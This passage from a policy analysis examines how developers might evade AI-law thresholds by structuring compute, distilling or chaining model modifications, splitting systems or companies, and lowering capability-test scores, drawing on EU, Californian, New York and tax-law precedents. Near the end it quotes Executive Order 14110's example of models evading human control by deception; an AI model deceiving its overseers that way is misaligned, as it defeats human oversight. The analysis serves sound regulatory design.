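where C is the compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

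Providers must record their assumptions, but they may use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider can therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The choice of method can determine whether a model is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 9 × 10^24 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, a developer free to choose would prefer the first figure, which is below the threshold. The geometric mean is 1.06 × 10^25, which is above it.

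A drafter could also include a presumption that a model has crossed the threshold if the top of its uncertainty range has. With a 30% margin, the presumption would apply from a reported 7.7 × 10^24. This would cover some models that are below the threshold, but it would give developers a reason to measure carefully.

The total also depends on which kinds of operation are counted. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, so a developer can't lower the total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. But Article 51 refers only to floating-point operations, whereas the state laws also count operations on whole numbers. Some experimental networks replace most of their multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues estimate, from figures on energy use, that this could reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. At 0.16, a training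 run that would normally count as 10^26 FLOP would count as less than 3 × 10^24. The state laws' wording is safer but doesn't entirely solve this problem, because each of the simpler operations also does less work.

### What the state laws name

California's SB 53 counts the compute for the "original training run" and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. New York and Illinois use the same test. This test closes a gap in SB 1047. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. A developer could apparently have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25 without the bill covering it.

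The new wording leaves other gaps. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and improves it by reinforcement learning with another 2 × 10^25. The developer also uses 1 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private training data for it with another model. The developer then merges in the weights of a sibling model, which was trained separately with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Items that SB 53 plainly names |
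|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | not named |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Merged sibling model | 3 × 10^25 | not named |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |

In the EU the difference has no effect, because both totals are far above 10^25. In California it determines whether the model is a frontier model. The state could argue that writing the data was part of the training run, but this would bring the total only to 9 × 10^25. It would also have to show that the sibling's training compute counts. Merging is arguably a "material modification", but averaging two sets of weights takes very little compute, and the statute doesn't clearly count the 3 × 10^25 used earlier to train the sibling.

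A legislature could fix this by adding "the computing power used to train any weights, or to generate any non-public data, from which the developer made the model". It should also say that shared computing power counts only once. If the model and its sibling were both built from the same base model, adding their full totals would count the base model's computing power twice.

### Counting everything unless the rule exempts it

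A list like California's always risks omitting techniques that come into use after the legislature writes it. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend an approach that is "inclusionary by default", which counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the model unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. In doubtful cases, they count computation if it changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

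The second question matters a great deal for models that learn by practice. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Reasoning models also learn partly from their own attempts at problems, so a drafter should say that "reinforcement learning" includes the compute used to produce those attempts.

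The study by Erben and colleagues is more lenient than the guidelines on two points. First, it would generally leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, even if that data is private, although Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the EU Act's preamble mentions synthetic data. Their total for the worked example would be about 1.1 × 10^26. Second, if a developer builds a mixture of experts out of existing models, they would count only the compute of the largest. A mixture of experts is a single network that contains many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each token.

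Suppose a developer combines ten models that each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Commission would add the ten together and get 9 × 10^25. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the result counts as only 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. They concede that developers could use their rule to hide compute, but recommend it because it is practical and they saw no evidence of anyone exploiting it. The Commission's rule is better for a statute, because evidence of exploitation would appear only after models had already avoided the law.

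Counting all the compute behind a merged model can exaggerate what it can do, because merging two models doesn't usually double their capability. Developers may avoid merging, a useful technique, to keep their totals down. Erben and colleagues also warn that each definition gives developers a reason to invent designs that comply on paper but defeat its purpose, and they think the meaning of "cumulative compute" could need constant reassessment. A statute should therefore contain the general rule and leave the list of examples to an agency that can change it.

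The computation a model uses when it answers requests is hard to include in any such total. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting it into training compute. They estimate that a model given 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can perform like one trained with about 100 times the compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the usual level would then count as 10^26 FLOP. But the developer has to know before training whether the law applies, and users may decide much later how long the model should work. The conversion rate also differs between tasks and comes from a 2023 analysis, published before reasoning models. Giving the model plenty of computing time when testing its capabilities would be simpler.

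### Distilled models

Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps it for internal use. The company then uses 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training examples with the parent, and 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a much smaller student model on them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25. The Commission expressly lists the parent's training compute among the compute that a provider need not include, although some law firms' summaries say that it counts.

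The Commission could also argue that the student is a later stage of the parent. It says it understands "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. But a student that starts from fresh weights has its own pretraining run, and if this argument always worked, the exclusion for parents would have very little effect. The Commission could more easily act against the parent. It regards a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product, and making the student might be such a process.

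Under California law the parent is a frontier model but the student is not, so an incident involving only the student does not have to be reported.

The original text of New York's law, which the legislature replaced in March 2026, explicitly covered a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, the compute for the student in the example would have cost $7 million or $8 million, so the law would have applied. If the price of computing halved, the same student would fall below the $5 million threshold and the law would not cover it.

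The clause had other weaknesses. It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A developer could argue that the definition excluded a student model as large as its parent, or that reinforcement learning in which the parent scores the student's outputs was not supervised learning. The clause also applied only to students of models that had crossed the compute threshold, so a model distilled from a student below the threshold was not covered.

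Pistillo and Villalobos offer two alternatives. The first would cover any student whose parent had crossed the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. This would be very hard to avoid, but without some minimum it would also cover a tiny email-sorting model trained on a frontier model's examples. A developer who distils another company's model also may not know the parent's compute.

Their second proposal would lower the threshold in proportion to the compute that reuse saves, which they estimate at up to about tenfold. For a reused model, a threshold of 10^26 would become 10^25, and the EU's 10^25 would become 10^24. The evidence for the factor of ten is old and mixed. It comes from experiments published between 2018 and 2023, several of them on small language models or on programs that learned to play games. Some measured the compute saved, while others measured the number of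 training steps or the size of the finished model. In one, distillation matched ordinary training with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most such experiments were not designed to measure the saving.

A statute could avoid choosing a factor by requiring anyone who knowingly trains a general-purpose model largely on a frontier model's outputs to compare the two on tests of dangerous capabilities. The statute would cover the student if it scored close to the parent. The email sorter would score far below the parent and stay outside the definition. Developers would still dispute what "largely" means, so the agency would need to set a figure.

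### When one company modifies another's model

California's law sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning. If a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and a student fine-tunes it overnight on a home computer, the new version's total exceeds the threshold. Read literally, the law may make the student a frontier developer. The student would be exempt from the duties of large developers, but would still have to report critical safety incidents. Many people modify models this way. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, one website held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

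The European Commission avoids this with a one-third rule. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison with the earlier draft, notes that the final text expressly limits the rule to outside companies, so the original provider's own changes never create a new model.

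The Commission used a fraction because training a bigger model on the same additional data takes more compute. But a fraction also gives a bigger allowance to companies that modify the most powerful models. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, another company can add 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the EU's threshold for a model trained from scratch, without becoming a provider.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and publishes the weights. Companies B, C and D then modify it one after another, each staying just under one third. The Commission measures the third against "the original model", but it does not say whether C's original is A's model or the version C received from B.

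| After the work of | Total if each company compares with A's model | Total if each compares with the version it received |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| B | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| C | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| D | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The true totals would be slightly lower. The model crosses the 10^25 threshold as soon as B finishes and ends at about twice that level, but none of the three has become its provider. The compute used to train inherited weights counts towards the total, but only a provider has to calculate that total. The guidelines also don't specify whether a single company must add up the compute from several modifications of its own.

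The Commission treats the one-third figure as only an indication of whether the company significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If B, C and D were working on A's behalf, the Commission would treat their changes as part of A's model. It may look at who controls the weights to decide who really made a modification.

The same chain also causes a problem in California, at a larger scale. If A uses 9 × 10^25 operations and the others add 5 × 10^24 each, the final total is 1.05 × 10^26. But SB 53 refers to modifications that "the developer" applies, so D could argue that it has to count only A's original run and its own work, which come to 9.5 × 10^25.

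Pistillo and Villalobos would use 15% instead of a third, and would add modifications together. They derive the figure from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of scaling laws. In its data, random variation in a model's prediction errors was about 1%, so they treat 2% as the smallest reliably detectable improvement. Errors fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement needs 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more.

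This calculation assumes that fine-tuning has the same effect as a little more pretraining, which is often wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% of its original compute. A company that fine-tunes a model specifically for cyberattacks could make it much more dangerous while staying far below either limit.

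Pistillo and Villalobos would also ignore fine-tuning below 15% when the original developer does it, but there is no good reason for that. A developer who pretrained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could add 1.3 × 10^25 more and still count as below 10^26. The original developer already keeps records of its compute and can easily calculate the total. A minimum makes sense only for outsiders, who might otherwise come under the law by accident.

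A better clause would make the original developer count all the compute. An outsider that modified the model would become responsible once the compute used for all modifications since the original release, whoever made them, passed a set share of the original compute, or if its own changes added a dangerous capability. Each company that passed on the weights would have to include the running total. A company that received no total could use a default figure, as in the Commission's rule.

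### Detecting a divided training run

These rules depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. A developer might try to hide the size of a training run by splitting it across several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit. They argue that cloud companies could detect it from records they mostly keep already.

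Seferis and Fist's method begins by sorting computing jobs. A job counts as training if the customer says so, or if its total operations, its speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data all exceed set limits. If only some exceed them, it counts as potential training. The limit for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because the aim is to find pieces of a split training run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26.

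The second step is to add together a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, because a developer may be passing a half-trained model from one to the next, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined operations or the combined speed are too high, an inspector investigates. If a developer adds pointless activity to disguise training as, say, weather forecasting, the job would still exceed the limits, because the extra activity can only increase the measurements.

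Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record the necessary measurements without seeing the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The last assumption means that the method doesn't have to stop slow training. If a developer can avoid detection only by taking three years or more, the model will be out of date when it is ready. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes three years at roughly 10^18 operations per second, so the method only has to detect runs faster than that.

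The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part, and that the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not build the system alone. They add that cloud records are less useful as a check when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. A developer with its own data centres may have no outside supplier to report it.

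The method also needs reliable checks of customers' identities, because it adds up each customer's jobs separately. If three companies with no visible connection each run a third of the training, someone has to discover that they are linked before their jobs can be added together.

The main technical limit is training that needs very little communication. Normally the machines in a training run exchange huge amounts of data after every step, which is easy to notice. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only in experiments with models of up to a billion parameters and four groups of eight chips. Seferis and Fist argue that in frontier training even a thousandth of the normal traffic would be conspicuous, especially because it would come at regular intervals. They accept that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine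 them at the end. Their evidence on this dates from 2024 or earlier, so the method's margin of safety may be smaller now. They also reasoned through the possible cases rather than testing the method on real cloud records, and the public records don't represent frontier training.

The method is designed to find one large training run that has been split up. It would not detect a distilled model, because training the student is a small training run. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest looking at the model's performance. If a model performs far better than its reported compute would predict, the regulator should ask how the developer made it. Some of these models will be efficient, as Anthropic says its own are, so high performance does not prove that the report was false. Employees who know where the data and weights came from could often settle the matter sooner, if the law protects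 them when they speak to the regulator.

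## Systems made of several models, and developers made of several companies

A count of training compute covers one model at a time, so even an accurate count can miss a product made of several models or a developer split into several companies.

### Which unit the law should name

*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by Harned on the law firm Fenwick's website, describes a technique called mixture of agents. Several language models answer the same question, and another model uses their answers to write its own. Language models tend to do better when they are given another model's answer, even if a weaker model wrote it. Researchers combined six openly available models in this way and scored higher than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on a test of chat answers called AlpacaEval 2.0. Each of the six had taken less than 10^26 operations to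 train. The test roughly predicts which answers people prefer, so the result doesn't show that a combination of safe models can be dangerous.

The danger is clearer when the parts have different skills. Suppose a company sells a product for breaking into networks, made of three parts. One model plans the attack but can't write working code. A second model writes code but loses track of long tasks. The third part is an ordinary scanning program that lists the computers on a network and any outdated software on them. No part can break into a network by itself, but together they can.

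A drafter can apply the rule to each model, to the system as supplied, or to the function the system performs for the user.

| Unit | What the regulator examines | How a developer might avoid the rule | Harmless products it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Each trained network | Combine several models that each fall outside the definition | A powerful model that only ever works inside a safe product |
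| System as supplied | Everything the seller delivers as one product | Sell the parts separately and let customers connect them | Ordinary software with a small model inside |
| Function | Whatever performs a named task | Describe the task differently, or leave a person nominally in charge | Simple tools that help with the same task |

Duties to protect a model's weights or give notice of a training run have to apply to the model, because they begin before any product exists. Duties to test for dangerous capabilities should also apply to the system. The company in the example might then leave out the scanner and tell customers where to download one. A definition of "system" should therefore include "any component that the supplier provides, recommends or sets the product up to use".

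A rule based on function is the hardest to avoid by rearranging a system's parts, because the function stays the same however many parts perform it. The difficulty is deciding how much a part must contribute before the rule applies to it.

### Article 6(3) and the system sold as harmless pieces

The EU AI Act defines high-risk systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, by their function. An annex lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit and policing, and a system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of those uses. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four conditions, any one of which is enough for an exemption.

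A company could try to fit hiring software into these conditions by dividing it into four modules:

| Module | What it does | Condition the company might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Turns CVs into structured data | A narrow procedural task |
| Finder | Picks out the passages that match the job | A preparatory task |
| Checker | Flags where a recruiter's shortlist departs from past hiring | Detecting deviations from earlier decisions |
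| Editor | Rewrites the recruiter's reasons for rejecting people | Improving completed human work |

The recruiter makes every decision, but mainly sees what the finder selects and gets a warning after any unusual choice. Together, the four modules could influence who gets the job far more than any one of them alone.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would defeat this plan. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system. A module within it loses its exemption even if it would qualify alone. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Parts that are "genuinely separable" and don't feed into the decision can remain exempt, which protects a company that sells only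 document-filing software.

The draft also interprets the four conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that ranks documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful" does not. The finder might therefore not qualify for the exemption, even when assessed separately. A provider also can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to take part.

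This reading is not yet settled. Secure Privacy, a company that publishes compliance advice, reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and even then they will not be law. The reading also depends on the combined "intended purpose" of the parts, which the provider defines. If four unrelated companies each sold one module, it might be that none of them intended any purpose for the whole system. The Act partly deals with this, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. That could be the employer who connected the modules, but an employer who can't see inside them would struggle to carry out a software maker's duties.

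### The profiling override and the register

Under Article 6(3), a system for one of the listed uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Under the European Commission's draft, profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. In the draft's example, software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

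Most software that helps choose between people has to evaluate them, so a provider can't easily remove the profiling and keep the product useful. But the definition of profiling requires both processing personal data and using it to evaluate a person, and a provider could try to split these between modules. The reader module handles personal data without evaluating anyone. A separate scoring module could evaluate candidates using only numbers with no names attached, and its provider could argue that these are not personal data. That argument is weak if someone can match the numbers to the candidates again, but to rule it out, the override also has to apply to the whole system. The override also does little where the decision isn't about a person, as with software that helps run a water supply.

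A provider who claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and must register the system in an EU database. The authorities can fine a provider that misclassified its system to get round the rules. An official might also detect a divided product by noticing that one company has registered four exempt modules for the same use. But a company that considers its product outside the annex doesn't have to register it.

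The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) kept the register but shortened its entries. It deleted two items, including the short summary of why the provider thinks the exemption applies. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and competitors can no longer check the reasoning in the database. The amendment also postponed the rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how providers will respond to them.

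### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by a person.

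Suppose an employer gives 30% of the weight to a CV score, 30% to a video interview score, 30% to a personality test score and 10% to a manager's opinion. Software produces the first three, so it accounts for 90% of the decision. But the three scores have equal weight, so none has more weight than every other criterion, and the employer can argue that the law covers none of the tools. If one program combined the three into one score with 90% of the weight, the law would clearly apply. A court might treat the three as one tool, especially if the same company sold them together, but the rules include no test for when to do so.

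For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless" and pointed to the wide discretion it gives employers.

The missing audits do not prove that employers avoided the law. Some employers may not use such software. Others may use it but actually leave the decision to people, which the law allows. Some may have avoided the law by rearranging the weights on paper while recruiters continued to follow the software, and others may be breaking it. An outsider can't tell these employers apart, because each employer decides whether its own tools are in scope and doesn't have to publish that decision. The researchers therefore did not treat a missing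 audit as evidence of a violation.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's later audit of how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. Plain violations may therefore explain some of the missing audits, but nobody has measured how many employers redesigned their hiring to stay outside the definition.

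The city could learn much more by copying the European register. An employer that uses hiring software but considers it out of scope would have to file a short explanation, including the weight it gives each score. Officials could then find the employer that gives three scores equal weight without inspecting every company in the city.

### Counting affiliates

California's SB 53 deals better with divided companies than with divided systems. Its stricter duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, whether directly or through intermediaries.

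For example, a group might put its research lab in one company, with revenue of $20 million, and its chatbot business in another, with revenue of $600 million. The law's affiliate clause adds the two revenues together, so the lab is a large frontier developer. Without that clause, the group could have avoided the stricter duties by registering a separate company for the lab, at little cost.

The clause adds together affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose two sister companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to training the same model. The total exceeds 10^26, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" used, so each company could argue that it used too little to qualify. The state might then have to show that one company was acting for the other. The legislature could prevent this argument by adding "together with its affiliates"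 to the compute test as well.

SB 53 also leaves "control" undefined. Lawyers could argue over whether a technology company controls a lab if it owns 45% of the lab, supplies all its chips and has the sole right to sell its models. The Future of Life Institute's model bill instead requires "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of AI models, and it excludes passive investors and lenders. This would cover a manager who owns no shares, but it might miss a parent company that wholly owns the lab and sets its budget but leaves daily decisions to the lab's staff.

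It would be safer to define control as holding most of the votes, being able to appoint most of the directors, or directing the AI work in practice. If a pension fund owned most of a small lab and most of a supermarket chain, the supermarket's revenue would then count toward the lab's total. That is acceptable for a revenue test, since the fund could probably afford the lab's compliance costs. For a compute test, the law should add up only the compute that affiliates use on the same model or system.

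The EU recently made a similar correction. Its AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union extended this to providers in the same undertaking, which broadly means the same corporate group. A group can no longer change its supervisor just by placing the model in one subsidiary and the system built on it in another.

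### Rules against splitting in competition and tax law

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain financial criteria and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It defines a company to include every business in the group under common control, so a company can't avoid gatekeeper status by creating subsidiaries. Article 13 also forbids a company from dividing its services by "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get round the numerical thresholds.

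If an online marketplace with 60 million users became two apps with 30 million each, the European Commission could therefore still designate the company as a gatekeeper. It can also demand information as soon as it suspects such a split. These powers would suit an AI law, because an outsider rarely knows how the parts of a product fit together. The weakness is that Article 13 applies to splits made "in order to" circumvent the thresholds, and a company can usually offer an engineering reason for having two apps. (Purpose tests are a large subject in tax law.)

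British tax law relies less on the purpose of a split. A business must register for value-added tax (VAT) once its yearly taxable sales exceed a threshold, which rose to £90,000 in April 2024. Suppose a couple run a pub. One sells £70,000 of drinks a year and the other, as a separate business, sells £40,000 of meals from the pub's kitchen to the same customers. The tax authority can direct that the two count as one business, which then has sales of £110,000 and must register.

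Until 1997 the authority had to show that avoiding registration was a main reason for such a split. Parliament replaced that test with one of whether the separation is artificial, which depends on how closely the businesses are linked financially, economically and organisationally. An official can check the relevant facts, such as shared bank accounts, customers, staff and premises, without knowing why the couple split the business.

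But a British direction does not affect earlier sales. That is tolerable for a pub, because the government may lose only a few thousand pounds before anyone notices. A divided AI developer might train and release a dangerous model before anyone notices. An AI law should therefore count connected parts together automatically and leave official directions for doubtful cases.

### What Japanese companies did at a VAT threshold

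Companies do split in response to thresholds, sometimes for small rewards. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied the 3% VAT that Japan introduced in April 1989. Companies with yearly sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a simplified calculation, which assumed that their taxable purchases were 80% of their sales. A company whose purchases were actually 65% of sales got credit for tax it had never paid. Near the threshold, this was worth up to 3% × (80% − 65%) × 500 million, or 2.25 million yen a year. A company with sales of 900 million yen was too large to qualify, but it could split into two companies with sales of 450 million each, and both could claim the credit.

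Onji (2006), an earlier version of the study, compares the sales of about 14,800 companies a year, all in groups headed by a publicly traded parent, before and after the tax. By 1990 the concentration of companies at the threshold was 12.4% higher than in 1988, while companies with sales of 570 to 990 million yen had become relatively less common. Changes in the companies' industries, ages and other characteristics explained very little of the increase. The same tests found no significant shift between 1998 and 2000, when the threshold was no longer 500 million yen.

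Companies might have bunched below the threshold by limiting their sales instead of splitting, so Onji also examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Onji attributes 10.7% to 12.7% of the companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991 to the tax. Much of the response came within 18 months of the tax taking effect, and a gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to produce it.

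Japan's economy was booming at the time, and a boom produces new companies anyway. Onji allowed for this by comparing how often groups founded small and large subsidiaries. The estimate could still be too high if the boom itself favoured small subsidiaries. The response was also concentrated among smaller parent companies and was not significant among larger ones.

Japan had a rule against such splits, but it was easy to avoid. The tax office combined a new company with its parent only if related parties closely held the new company's shares and the parent had founded it by contributing assets other than cash, so a group could avoid the rule by paying cash for the shares. Even when the rule applied, the office taxed the new company separately in later years if it belonged to a different industry category.

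One delivery company belonged to a trucking group whose owner was the official representative of all 41 subsidiaries. As the tax bill was passing the lower house, the group founded another company with the same representative, address and telephone number. The two companies' combined sales were 529 million yen, so a single company would have exceeded the threshold. But the new company was in a different industry category, and the group held less than half of its voting shares. Onji thinks the tax office probably taxed the two separately. The British test would very likely have combined them.

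An AI company could gain far more than $25,000 a year by splitting, but dividing a lab whose researchers work closely together might also cost far more. The Japanese groups often separated their transport divisions, which could run fairly independently. An AI developer could most easily separate its sales, its data centres or the teams that produce training data, so an aggregation rule should cover these even if all the researchers stay in one company.

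### When parts should count as one

Three facts can show that parts belong together: the same people control them, someone designed them to work together, and someone supplies or uses them together. Each is too broad by itself. A company may control a weather model and a chatbot that never exchange data. Programmers design web browsers to work with almost every website. A user may have two rival chatbots open on the same laptop.

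Requiring all three would be too easy to avoid, because a developer could hire an independent contractor to build one part. A better rule would always require joint supply or use, plus either of the other two. A developer can change ownership or paperwork cheaply, but it can't stop the parts from working together without losing what the combination can do. The clause might read:

"Models, tools and other components count as one system if a person supplies them for use together, or uses them together, and either (a) that person and its affiliates control them, or (b) someone designed or configured them to work together for that use."

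| Example | Supplied or used together | Common control | Designed or configured for that use | One system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialised models behind one chat window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company's weather model and chatbot, sold separately | No | Yes | No | No |
| A planning model and a scanner that an independent contractor built for it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two rival chatbots open on one laptop | Yes | No | No | No |

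A clause that counts several parts as one system only determines what the developer and the regulator should test, so a harmless combination stays outside a rule on dangerous capabilities. The clause doesn't deal with models made by merging or distilling other models, so the rules for counting compute still have to.

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free program that lets any language model run commands on a computer, and thousands of people use it for ordinary work. A company then connects it to two models and sells the result as a tool for breaking into networks. The company configured the parts for that use, so they form one system. But a carelessly worded law might also make the volunteer responsible for that system, even though the volunteer has never heard of the company and couldn't test its product.

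The clause therefore needs a second sentence: "The duties fall on the person who combined the components or supplied the combination, and not on a person who only made a component available for general use." The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the necessary information. This duty doesn't apply to people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

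A dishonest company might try to claim the volunteer's protection by publishing the planner, the code writer and the scanner under three different names, each with an open-source licence, along with a guide to turning them into an attack tool. Under the proposed wording, the company would still have supplied the combination, because it provided all the parts and explained how to join them for that use. The volunteer explains only how to connect the program to a model of the user's choice. Some guides will be harder to classify, since people who defend networks also publish instructions for testing them, but the classification should not depend on the licence or the price alone.

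The Future of Life Institute's bill offers a way to hold several companies responsible without deciding whether they form one developer. If a defective frontier model causes harm, each developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause can be liable for all of it, and can then seek contributions from the others. A volunteer who wrote only a connecting program would probably not belong to any of these groups. Because this liability applies after the harm, it can't replace a duty to test the system first.

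No definition will help much if unconnected people publish harmless parts and a criminal combines them, because the only person who assembled the system will not report it. The law can still require developers of the most capable models to test those models with the tools that users are likely to add.

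## Wording a capability test that a developer cannot pass or fail at will

A capability criterion depends on what the finished model can do, so a developer can't avoid it by training with less compute. A distilled model that can break into a network meets the criterion even if the law doesn't count the compute used to train its parent model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, most current policies leave that compute out.

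A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. A model that writes a working attack program in 10% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The 65% figure matters for a hacker, who can see at once which program worked, but the 10% figure may be closer to the truth for a novice making a toxin, who can't tell a good recipe from a bad one. If the law doesn't specify how many attempts to allow, the developer will choose the number.

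Developers usually want their models to score well, so people who design tests mostly guard against inflated scores. But under a legal threshold, a developer who wants to stay outside the definition needs a low score, which is much easier to get deliberately than a high one. The result also comes late, after the developer has spent most of the money on training.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

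President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a drafter could still use two of its phrases. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the definition in full. The definition covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", great skill at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

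A model still met the definition even if users received it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training the model to refuse or by putting a filter in front of it.

The rest of the definition was weaker because a model also had to meet every other condition: it had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), and apply across a wide range of contexts. A distilled model with 9 billion parameters could have taught a novice to make nerve gas and still fallen outside the definition.

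The order also did not define "easily" or "high levels of performance". It applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, and nobody can test a model that a company only intends to build. The order required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until it did, the duties depended on compute: more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

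### How much work the testers should put in

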